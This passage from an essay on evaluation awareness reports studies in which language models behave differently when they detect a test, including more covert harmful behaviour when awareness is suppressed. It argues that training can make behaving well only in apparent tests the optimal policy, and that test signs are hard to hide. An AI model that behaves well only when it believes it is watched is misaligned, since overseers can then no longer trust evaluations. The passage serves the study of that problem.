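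It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse when it is aware of being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it. This result fits what most people fear, which is that tests make models look safer than they are.

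A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often in the test (57% to 84% of cases) than in real use (5% to 24%).

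The models' guesses about what the test was measuring seem to explain this. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions and was trying to pass the wrong test. These figures are weaker evidence than a matched pair would be, since the real cases only roughly resembled the test. The models also made their own guesses rather than being assigned them, so some versions of the task may have been both more confusing and harder.

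Whether training gives a model an incentive to respond to the signs of a test depends on which behaviour is rewarded when those signs are absent. Suppose graders reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests and never see the rest. Behaving well everywhere is then optimal, so there is no response incentive on the signs. But behaving well only in apparent tests earns the same reward, so the rewards don't discourage it. If the model also gains a little by cutting corners when nobody is grading, behaving well only in apparent tests becomes the only optimal policy, as with the agent that obeyed only on inspection days.

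The university could prevent a response to race by removing an input, but testers may not be able to remove every sign of a test. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models gets better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Inconsistent tool responses can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations. Testers can still add or remove one obvious sign and compare the results. But if the model already suspects a test in both versions, the comparison may show no difference even though the model would behave differently in real use.
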